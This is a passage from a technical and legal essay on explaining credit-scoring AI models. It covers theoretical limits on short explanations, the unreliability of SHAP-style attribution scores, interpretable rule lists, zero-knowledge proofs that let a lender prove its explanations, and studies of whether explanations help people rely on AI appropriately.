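Most of the explanations discussed so far concern one decision, which is often all an applicant needs. An auditor or a legislator may want a short account of the whole model that is accurate for every possible applicant. No such account exists for a complicated enough model. The proof is short, but it rules out less than it seems to, as do two other theorems about the limits of explanation. Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read, which she thinks are rarely much less accurate.

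### Explanations shorter than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function g that stands in for the model f. Its simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. The central theorem is

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for some input x

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. To see why, suppose g agreed with f on every input. The short program for g would then also compute f, so f would have a shorter program than its shortest one. The theorem is a precise version of Rudin's remark that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model.

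Very few possible models have an explanation that is both short and exact. If ten yes-or-no features describe each applicant, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of applicant. A model can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 programs of at most 100 bits, so fewer than one model in 2⁹²³ has an exact explanation that short. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. A full page holds roughly 24,000 bits, which is enough to explain any model with ten features. It is too short for almost all models with twenty, because twenty features allow over a million kinds of applicant.

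Tolerating some error doesn't help with most of these models. Suppose somebody creates a model by tossing a coin for each of the 1,024 kinds of applicant. Any particular explanation will probably match about half of the results, and by a standard inequality its chance of matching three quarters is at most e⁻¹²⁸. The chance that at least one of 2¹⁰¹ explanations does so well is below 1 in 2⁸³. Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the complete table of outputs, but it fails there because an explanation could copy all but a few dozen rows and be wrong only on some of those.

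Unlike a series of coin tosses, a trained model's outputs can be compressed a great deal. A network with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible inputs, but if it has 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, a program of little more than 320,000 bits can reproduce it exactly. A good approximation might be far shorter. The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong on at least one input.

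Program length is also a poor measure of what people can understand. "Approve if the middle digit of the squared account number is odd" is a very short rule, but nobody would learn much from it. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a supervisor couldn't use it as a test.

### Does this limit affect the law?

Rao derives a trilemma from the theorem, which is that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capability, explanations that people can follow, and negligible explanation error all at once. Rao argues that when a model's complexity is well beyond what people can follow, any explanation simple enough to follow gets at least one output wrong. If the model only approves or refuses, the explanation gives the opposite decision in that case.

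This argument works only if one measures an explanation by its worst error. An explanation that fails for one kind of applicant in a billion has an average error that most supervisors would call negligible. The argument also requires clearly separate outputs, such as "approve" and "refuse". If the model's output is a probability of default, an explanation could be off by 0.0001 for every applicant and still be good enough.

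Neither Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act nor the GDPR requires "full explainability" with no error, a requirement that would conflict with the theorem. Rao suggests that Article 13 may contain a contradiction, since under it high-risk systems should be both interpretable and accurate. But deployers can interpret an output without a short function that matches the model on every input, and Article 86 and the GDPR concern what happened in one person's case.

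The theorem also applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. A true statement about one decision can be short no matter how complicated the model is. An abductive explanation, for example, never lists more features than the model has inputs, even if the model has billions of weights.

Rao agrees that a model is easier to explain near one input than everywhere. He proves that the error of a local explanation is at most as large as that of a global one, because an explanation that works everywhere also works near each input. The proof of a stronger claim, that the required length grows only logarithmically, works only where the model barely changes. For example, suppose a model gives an applicant a 20% probability of default, and that probability can change by at most one percentage point per €1,000 of income. Then "about 20%" is accurate to within two points for everyone who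 earns within €2,000 of her and otherwise resembles her. This explanation is simple and accurate, but it only repeats the model's output without giving a reason for it.

A single decision isn't always easier to explain than the whole model, either. A model that approves anyone with an even number of "yes" answers among ten features has a one-line description. But changing any one answer reverses its decision, so the abductive explanation of every decision includes all ten features.

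Rao's practical advice is more convincing than the trilemma. Rao says regulators should state how complicated an explanation may be, how much error they will accept, and for which inputs and purposes, with stricter limits on error for riskier uses.

### When attribution scores are no better than guessing

A feature attribution has only one number per feature, so it is simple enough for most readers. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of methods, a user cannot always infer from those numbers how the model would respond if a feature changed. The group includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

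The proof relies on two properties of these methods, completeness and linearity. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Take two models that score applicants by income alone. Half of all applicants earn between €25,000 and €35,000, spread evenly, and our applicant earns €30,000.

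| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output at €25,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Output at €30,000 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output at €35,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average output for people outside this range | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average output for everyone | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score for income | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Completeness requires the score to be 0.5 − 0.3 in both cases. A small rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, and she can't tell from the score which model she faces. The general proof extends this to any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant. It keeps that behaviour fixed and changes the model farther from her until the average produces the desired score.

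Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the scores to decide between two such behaviours. Specificity is the test's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives one half for each, so in the worst case the scores are worth no more than the coin.

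The theorem applies only when the feature is continuous or takes more than a few values, the comparison population includes people outside the neighbourhood, and the possible models include functions made of joined straight lines, which ordinary neural networks can represent. It therefore does not cover linear models, whose behaviour all the usual methods recover correctly, or the loan model's yes-or-no features.

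The result is also a worst case, so it doesn't show how often training produces models like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, LIME and the model's slope at the input sometimes did much better. LIME deserves credit for this, since its local fit is at least about small changes. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

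Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow in general.

A lender can't rely on SHAP scores, even perfectly calculated ones, for the kind of counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in its GDPR ruling *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

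A lender can simply change the data and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random trials will detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided its output can't change too abruptly. In their example, ten features can each change by 5%, and the user wants to know whether the output can move by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a small credit model, 20,000 runs take little computation, but the applicant usually can't run the model at all.

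### Transparency as guaranteed computation

Boche and colleagues, who want every factor behind a decision to be visible, turn that demand into a condition on computers: the output must depend only on the input and not on how the machine happens to store it. A digital computer can't hold most real numbers exactly. It works with approximations r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on to the true value x, where

|rₖ − x| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

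A function meets the condition if some program can take any such approximations and return an answer within any margin of error the user chooses. Boche and colleagues use the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, to determine which functions qualify.

They apply the condition to inverse problems, such as reconstructing a medical image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. Many images fit the same measurements, so a method needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule, called basis pursuit, is

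minimise Σ |xᵢ| subject to ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y is the measurements, A describes how the scanner produces them, and ε is the allowed mismatch. Boche and colleagues report that for a range of values of ε, no Turing machine can solve all such problems with guaranteed accuracy, so no digital procedure can produce a neural network guaranteed to solve them all.

A version with two pixels, one measurement and no noise shows the difficulty. The pixels must satisfy x₁ + a·x₂ = 1, and the rule picks the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|. All the brightness goes into the second pixel if a is slightly above 1, and into the first if a is slightly below 1. Suppose a is exactly 1. The program has to answer after reading finitely many approximations of a, and those also fit values slightly above and slightly below 1. It would give the same answer for all of these values, so it must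 be badly wrong for some.

The general proof uses a set of whole numbers for which no program can always decide membership. It constructs one reconstruction problem for each number, whose solutions show whether that number is in the set. A program that solved every problem accurately could therefore decide membership for every number, so no such program can exist. The result holds even if the inputs are bounded and the problems are numerically well behaved.

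A Blum-Shub-Smale machine, an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly, can check whether a is greater than 1. Boche and colleagues report that it can solve basis pursuit for real numbers. But it can't solve a similar problem, square-root lasso, because it can't compute square roots. Squaring one term in the formula makes the problem solvable.

None of this measures human understanding. Boche and colleagues note that both kinds of machine can reliably run an ordinary trained network, because the limit applies to finding the network. A lender's network with a billion weights could therefore meet their condition every time it refused an applicant, without anyone knowing why. The two-pixel problem fails the condition, although anyone can follow it. Boche and colleagues call the condition a minimum requirement for transparency, which is fairer than calling any system that meets it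 "transparent".

They also concede that nobody knows whether hardware could work like a Blum-Shub-Smale machine, since physical noise may prevent exact arithmetic. Their analysis ignores running time, and a narrower class of inverse problems might be solvable on digital computers. Most importantly for lending, the condition assumes that a correct answer exists for the program to approximate. A lender predicting whether somebody will repay has incomplete information and no formula for the right answer.

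### Models that people can read

A model short enough to read can serve as its own explanation, with no error. This gives up unrestricted capability in Rao's trilemma, but the restriction in Rao's proof is on program length, and a longer program doesn't necessarily predict better. A readable model can disagree with a black box about many applicants and still predict defaults equally well. Rudin can therefore accept that explanations of complex models are wrong somewhere while denying that accuracy requires such models.

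Her main example is the rule list, a series of if-then rules applied in order. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) searches for the list with the lowest

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter list. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

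Suppose the eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, and the only ones who repay are the three kinds that the loan model approves. These are the best lists with zero, one and two rules:

| Rule list | Errors | Cost at λ = 0.01 | Cost at λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse everyone | 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| If steady income, approve; otherwise refuse | 1/8 | 0.135 | 0.325 |
| If steady income and clean record, approve; else if steady income and guarantor, approve; otherwise refuse | 0 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

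At λ = 0.01, the third list has the best score. Any list with three or more rules has a penalty of at least 0.03 even if it makes no errors, so the algorithm can discard all such lists without evaluating them. More elaborate bounds of this kind let it prove that no better list exists. At λ = 0.2, the second list has the best score, and our applicant with only a steady income gets her loan. Both lists can correctly be called "certifiably optimal", so a lender that uses the label should also publish λ.

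CORELS found and certified its list for rearrest data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The certificate covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions the designer allowed, and it isn't evidence of fairness. Anyone who reads the list can see that it uses sex, and a lender that used sex in this way would be breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

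A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces points systems in which every feature gets a whole number between −10 and 10, often zero. One of its models predicts the risk of rearrest from five questions about age and past arrests, each worth one point or minus one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk and a total of 2 means 73.1%. The points version of the loan model has the same form.

Additive models are more flexible, since each feature can have a curve instead of a fixed number of points. They also need far fewer values than Rao's method for approximating smooth models, which divides the input space into cells and records a value for each. With ten features and ten steps per feature, Rao's method needs ten billion values and an additive model needs a hundred. However, an additive model can't represent interactions between features, and its curves can be misread. In an example from the home-equity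 credit data, Bassan and colleagues show that a reader might conclude that one feature alone secures a favourable output, when small changes in either of two others can reverse it.

### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. For tables of data with meaningful features, she writes, complex methods and much simpler ones often perform about equally well after proper preparation of the data. She gives three main examples:

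- The CORELS list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 factors.
- In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and then correct the data brought significant improvements.
- In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

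In the first example, matching COMPAS proves little about neural networks because, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and it would apparently be readable if it weren't secret. However, she also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrests no better than readable ones. The FICO result is the most relevant to lending. But all these comparisons date from the 2010s, and both kinds of model have changed since, so a lender can't use them to judge what it would lose today.

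Simple models that use fewer facts also leave less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that a test on clean data won't reveal. If clerks enter 1% of the facts wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Not every error changes the result. Errors are also easier to catch when there are fewer facts to check. An applicant with somebody else's default on her file is far more likely to notice it among three facts than among 130.

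Rudin also suspects that accurate, readable models exist in many fields. Her reasoning relies on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some margin of the best one. Because data are finite, this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably includes a readable model. Even if she is right, there is no guarantee that anyone can find it.

A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for applicants. Suppose 1% of applicants have steady income and a guarantor but no clean record. A lender that dropped guarantors from its rule would change its decisions for only that 1%, so its accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. Both rules could easily be in the set. But the people in that 1% would get a loan under one rule and be refused under the other, even though the lender can read and fully explain both rules.

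Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The proposal needs a definition of "equally accurate", because a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy means 5,000 extra errors in a million applications. It also gives vendors a reason not to search hard for an interpretable model, which can take a lot of computation and expert time to build. Her weaker proposal, which is easier to enforce, would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for banks, using simpler challenger models.

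### Images and language

Short rules work less well for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Rudin's alternative is a network with a prototype layer, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. The network bases its decision on a weighted sum of these similarities, so they explain how it actually made the decision. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

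The similarity scores still come from a large network that nobody can read. A viewer can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it matched them on colour, texture or lighting. If a small change to the photograph makes the network match the wrong throat, the prototypes won't explain why. The model is only partly readable, and Rao's limit still applies to the part that isn't.

Models that process language are even harder to explain both simply and accurately. Leonelli argues that Rudin wrote when developers could still choose between a readable model and a black box, and that large language models have removed this choice in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." For example, a lender cannot use a short list of rules to interpret an applicant's letter about a disputed default.

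But a system that needs a language model to read letters doesn't have to let that model make the decision. Leonelli proposes that the language model extract facts from text and pass them to a readable model of probabilities, which does the reasoning. A lender could similarly have a language model fill in the three features, then apply the loan rule to them. The applicant could then check both the facts and the rule. If the language model had misread her letter and recorded a default, she could see that the entry was false, though not what in the letter had caused the mistake. Leonelli regards translating text into fixed categories as the most uncertain part of the design, and the paper reports no tests of its accuracy.

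## How can an outsider check that an explanation is true?

A lender can publish a rule that anyone could understand and then decide applications some other way. So an applicant who receives an explanation has to trust both that it is true of a certain model and that this model made the decision. "You have neither a clean record nor a guarantor" is a sound explanation under the three-feature loan rule, but it would be useless to her if the lender had used a model that refuses people by postcode.

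Most of the methods so far address only the first claim, and they usually help only someone who can at least run the model. A certified explainer comes with a proof that its program is correct, but the applicant can't check whether the lender ran that program, or on which model.

### When the lender explains its own conduct

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, separate cooperative uses of explanation from adversarial ones. When a developer is debugging a model, everyone on the project wants the most informative explanation available. After a loan refusal, the applicant may want to use the explanation to prove discrimination, so the lender benefits from one that is hard to contest. The party that supplies a post hoc explanation can make it misleading.

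Even an honest lender has to choose which explanation to give. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person under a common kind of black-box model. An applicant who receives one of them can't tell why the lender picked it.

Applicants sometimes catch a bad explanation by noticing a contradiction. Clive compared his letter with Bessie's, and CK's very good score didn't fit with her refusal. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) objects that such checks put the whole burden on the customer, who would need many pairs of decisions and explanations but normally has only one.

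### Sealing the model in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that organisations design their systems from the start to produce evidence for later oversight. One of its tools is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. From any file, such as a model's weights, a program computes a short string (the commitment) and an opening key. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the organisation can't later produce a different file that fits it. The paper suggests publishing the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. If the organisation later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the published string.

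A common way to make a commitment is

c = H(model, r)

where H is a hash function, which scrambles a file of any length into a short string, and r is a long random number that serves as the key. The random number matters. There are only 2⁸ = 256 possible yes-or-no rules for three features, so without r a competitor could hash all 256 and see which one matches.

For a model this small, commitments alone can prove an explanation. Suppose the lender seals its decision for each of the eight kinds of applicant in a separate envelope and publishes all eight before it takes any applications. It then tells our applicant that it refused her because she has neither a clean record nor a guarantor, and opens the envelopes for (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Both contain "refuse", so the explanation is sound. The other six stay sealed, and she has learned nothing about the model that the explanation didn't already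 imply. To prove that both parts of the explanation are necessary, the lender could also open (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which contain approvals, but this reveals slightly more about the model.

This method becomes impractical with many features. Thirty yes-or-no features would require over a billion envelopes, and the lender would have to open a quarter of them to prove an explanation that names two features.

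### Proving a statement about a sealed model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. Kroll and colleagues propose that a decision-maker publish separate commitments to its rule, the data it used in a case and the decision it reached, then use such a proof to show that the rule applied to the data gives the decision. If somebody challenges the outcome, a court can order the decision-maker to open the commitments.

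The proof is useful even if a court will eventually inspect what the lender sealed. With a commitment alone, a lender could seal gibberish or lose the key, and the court could only punish the lender or presume that the contents would have counted against it. A lender that has sealed gibberish can't produce the proof.

To cover explanations as well, the lender proves that it knows weights W and a key r for which

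commit(W, r) = c, f(x) = y and E(f, x) = e

Here f is the model with weights W, c is the published commitment, x is the applicant's data, y is the decision, E is the explanation method and e is the explanation she received. She knows everything except W and r. The first equation links the proof to the sealed model. The second addresses her doubt about which model produced the decision, and the third her doubt about the explanation.

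Software turns the entire calculation into polynomial equations over whole numbers, and the lender commits to all the intermediate values. If the lender has cheated anywhere, two polynomials that should be equal will differ at almost every point, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose the cheating.

### A proof that LIME ran correctly

Yadav and colleagues built such a system for LIME. The structure of the model is public, and the lender commits once to its weights. It also publishes or commits to LIME's settings, such as the kernel width. For each applicant, the proof then covers these steps:

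1. Choosing the altered copies. The lender has committed to one random number and the applicant sends another. The copies depend on both, so neither side can select them.
2. Running the model. The lender proves the sealed model's output on every copy.
3. Weighting the copies. Proof systems handle exponentials badly, so the proof takes the values from a table.
4. Fitting the linear model. The proof doesn't repeat the search for the best fit. It compares the error of the lender's fit, including a penalty that favours short explanations, with a lower bound that no fit can beat. If the gap is at most ε, the lender's fit is within ε of the best possible.

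They tested it on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than a thousand weights, and each explanation used 300 copies. Producing a proof for a network took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors. Checking the proof took 0.12 seconds, and its size was about 13 kilobytes.

A variant called BorderLIME starts from a nearby point where the decision changes, because altered copies of an applicant far from the boundary may all get the same output, which doesn't help explain the decision. Its proofs took 4.85 minutes. Both versions require rounding the network's weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%. A lender would have to use the rounded network to make its decisions, because otherwise the proof would apply to a slightly different model.

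The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME gave a good answer. Yadav and colleagues used the LIME software's default kernel width, 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is about 1.3 for the loan model. With all eight applicants as the copies and no penalty, the refused applicant's scores are 0.59 for income and 0.41 each for the record and the guarantor. The lender could prove to her that it computed these scores correctly, even though they rank her steady income, the only thing in her favour, first. Sealing the kernel width in advance at least stops the lender from choosing a new one for each applicant.

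### Larger models and other statements

The closest successor from 2026 is *Cognitive oracles*, in which Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto prove both an image classifier's output and an activation map, which highlights the parts of the image that contributed to that output. In their example, satellite photographs determine who receives carbon credits, and a human jury can consult the map if somebody disputes the result. They also use small networks, and by their cost analysis the method is economically viable only if disputes are rare.

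Proofs of other statements already cover much larger models. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove that no small change to an input can alter a private network's decision. Their system, PANDA, searches outside the proof for bounds on the network's behaviour, then proves only that the bounds hold. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, prove that a private model meets a measure of fairness. Other systems prove only that a particular model produced a particular output. *VeriLoRA* (2025) surveys several of these, including one for GPT-2, an early language model.

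| Statement about the private model | Size of model | Time to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME ran correctly on it (ExpProof) | Under 1,000 weights | Up to 1.5 minutes |
| Small changes can't alter this decision (PANDA) | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |
| It meets a fairness measure (FairZK) | 47 million parameters | Under 6 minutes |
| It produced this output (GPT-2) | 117 million parameters | Under 25 seconds |

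The times come from different machines, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. LIME is slow partly because the lender must prove hundreds of outputs for a single explanation.

PANDA may matter more for explanation than its purpose suggests. VeriX and FAME use a verifier to check almost the same property that PANDA proves, except that they hold some features fixed. If the permitted change were set to zero for those features, the same kind of proof would show that the stated reasons guarantee the refusal within the chosen region, while keeping the weights secret. That would be more useful to an applicant than a certificate that LIME ran properly.

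A lender that used any of these methods would be an early adopter. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) finds that commercial use is small and concentrated around blockchain services. *zkComposer* (2026) describes how memory also limits the models and input sizes that current hardware can handle.

### What a valid proof leaves open

In the credit bureau example, the lender could prove both the refusal and the explanation even though the default on the applicant's file isn't hers. The proof still helps her a little, because it commits the lender to the data it used. She can see that the lender entered "no clean record" and dispute that entry.

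A lender could also seal a postcode rule and prove that it applied the rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this consistency "procedural regularity" and acknowledge that it doesn't make the rule good policy. They suggest proving further properties, for example that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender were reversed. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. A model that marks applicants down for part-time work could still pass the gender test. FairZK's proofs cover effects on groups, but somebody has to choose the measure of fairness.

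The proof also takes the sealed model as given, so it can't show that the lender built the model in good faith. For that, Yadav and colleagues recommend a separate proof of how the lender trained it. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

### Courts, auditors and logs

The older method is to let a trusted institution inspect the system. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lender that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority. This requires no cryptography, and a judge can ask questions that nobody anticipated when the lender designed its system. But the judge sees the model months or years after the lender refused credit, and has to trust the lender about which version was running at the time.

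A dated commitment would largely solve that problem. The size limits in the table apply to zero-knowledge proofs, but making a commitment takes little computation even for a very large model. A lender could therefore publish a commitment for every version it uses and open the relevant one if a court orders it to. The court could then rerun the applicant's case. Applicants who are following a counterfactual would also learn from a new commitment that the model has changed.

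Auditors can test a lender's decisions directly as well as check its explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that once an examiner can query the model, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions, for instance by comparing groups in a dataset she chooses. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but they go too far in calling the explanations useless at that point. A rejected applicant still needs a reason for the decision, and the auditor can help establish whether the reason given is true.

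They argue that no correct explanation exists to compare the lender's with. This is a fair objection to attribution scores, but an outsider can check with two queries whether the loan model refuses everyone who has neither a clean record nor a guarantor. For a large model, queries can find an exception but usually can't rule one out, so an auditor who has the weights can try to rule out exceptions with a verifier. Kroll and colleagues describe testing from the outside as the least powerful way to examine software. Bordt and colleagues expect that even with full access, an examiner would need considerable staff and resources to make use of it.

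Auditors and courts both depend on records. Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies that connect to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds behind a result. They warn that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn, and that without version records it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed outcome. A log that only the lender controls is also just another statement by an interested party. If the lender commits to each entry at the time of recording, it can't change the entry later unnoticed.

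### When the vendor holds the evidence

The lender may be unable to explain a refusal even if it wants to. Jankov and Piernot describe AI decisions as the product of a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations. The organisation with the legal duty to explain often lacks the evidence. Brännström and colleagues see the same difficulty in the AI Act's division between provider and deployer, which they say can hide how the system and its use fit together. Evidence about the vendor's model alone isn't enough to establish why the whole process rejected somebody.

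Suppose a vendor supplies the points version of the loan model, with two points for steady income and one each for a clean record and a guarantor. The lender sets the pass mark at 3. The vendor can explain why our applicant got 2 points, but it doesn't know that 2 points meant a refusal. The lender knows that she failed but not how the vendor reached her score.

The vendor and the lender could prove the explanation together. The vendor would prove, without revealing its formula, that anyone with neither a clean record nor a guarantor scores at most 2. The lender would show that it had committed to a pass mark of 3. Together these guarantee that anyone with neither is refused. The lender can't rely on the vendor's proof alone, because it would be just as valid with a pass mark of 2, under which the applicant would have got the loan.

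The lender has to arrange this before it buys the system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that public agencies consider vendors' openness alongside price and make data sharing a condition of the contract. A private lender could similarly insist on version records, notice of changes and access for auditors. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large vendor. Without them, it can give the applicant only the vendor's unverified account of the score.

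## Do explanations help people trust the right outputs?

A lender can prove that an explanation is true of its model, and the loan officer who reads it can still draw the wrong conclusion about the decision. She needs to notice when the model is wrong. Researchers have long hoped that explanations would help with this. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and helping users to "appropriately trust" AI was part of its stated aim, according to Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*

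### Three ways to measure trust

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate how much they trust a system, usually from 1 to 5. Researchers can also measure reliance, which is how often people follow the system's output. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

Many studies use only questionnaires to measure people's trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 papers that measured trust, which it defines as perceived confidence in a system's competence, and two that measured reliance.

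Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from a model, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The lender tries two kinds of explanation, A and B:

| | Right ones she follows (of 80) | Wrong ones she follows (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 68 | 12 | 80 | 76 |
| Explanation B | 60 | 5 | 65 | 75 |

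Explanation A leads to the most correct decisions, but only because it makes the officer agree with the model more often. She follows ten percentage points more of the right recommendations and ten points more of the wrong ones, which increases her correct decisions because the model is usually right. Explanation B helps her reject wrong outputs without rejecting any more of the right ones, which is what a lender should want from human oversight. If correct decisions were all that mattered, the lender could remove the officer and get 80 of them from the model alone. She might rate either explanation higher on a questionnaire.

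In symbols, if the model is right with probability q, then

share of correct decisions = q × P(follow | right) + (1 − q) × P(reject | wrong)

An explanation can raise the total while lowering the last term, so experiments need to report both terms.

Even then, the officer may follow a right recommendation only because she had already reached the same conclusion. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used a procedure that deals with this. People decide alone, see the AI's advice, and may then change their minds. Two shares are informative:

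- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong and the AI was right, how often she switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right and the AI was wrong, how often she kept her own.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared several ways to present explanations. Participants who reported more trust accepted more good corrections from the AI (higher relative AI reliance), but they also gave up more of their own correct answers (lower relative self-reliance).

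### A readable model that hid its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four early and influential experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear formula with either two or eight features, simple enough for anyone to read. Some participants saw the formula, which was a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments.

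In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The test of whether people could detect errors used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted much too high a price. People who could see this number corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation in a repeat with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. People who saw the formula also made larger errors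 on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model, so the result may not hold for an experienced loan officer with a short list of rules. But it is a problem for the view that readable models make oversight easier, and it can't be attributed to an unfaithful explanation.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Several earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in these studies the AI alone did better than the AI and people together. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and the two together with 75%. When the AI does better alone, anything that makes people defer to it will look helpful.

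Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME identified as most influential.

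People alone scored 82% on the beer reviews. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they scored 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw the LIME explanation, they scored 88%, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

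The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided and so may have learned to be sceptical.

Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, those who got explanations written by a person were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, but 70% of them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of the confidence-only group.

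### What have studies since 2025 found?

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, but it means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies used surveys or questionnaires and the rest used methods such as interviews, so the average doesn't show whether the trust was well placed.

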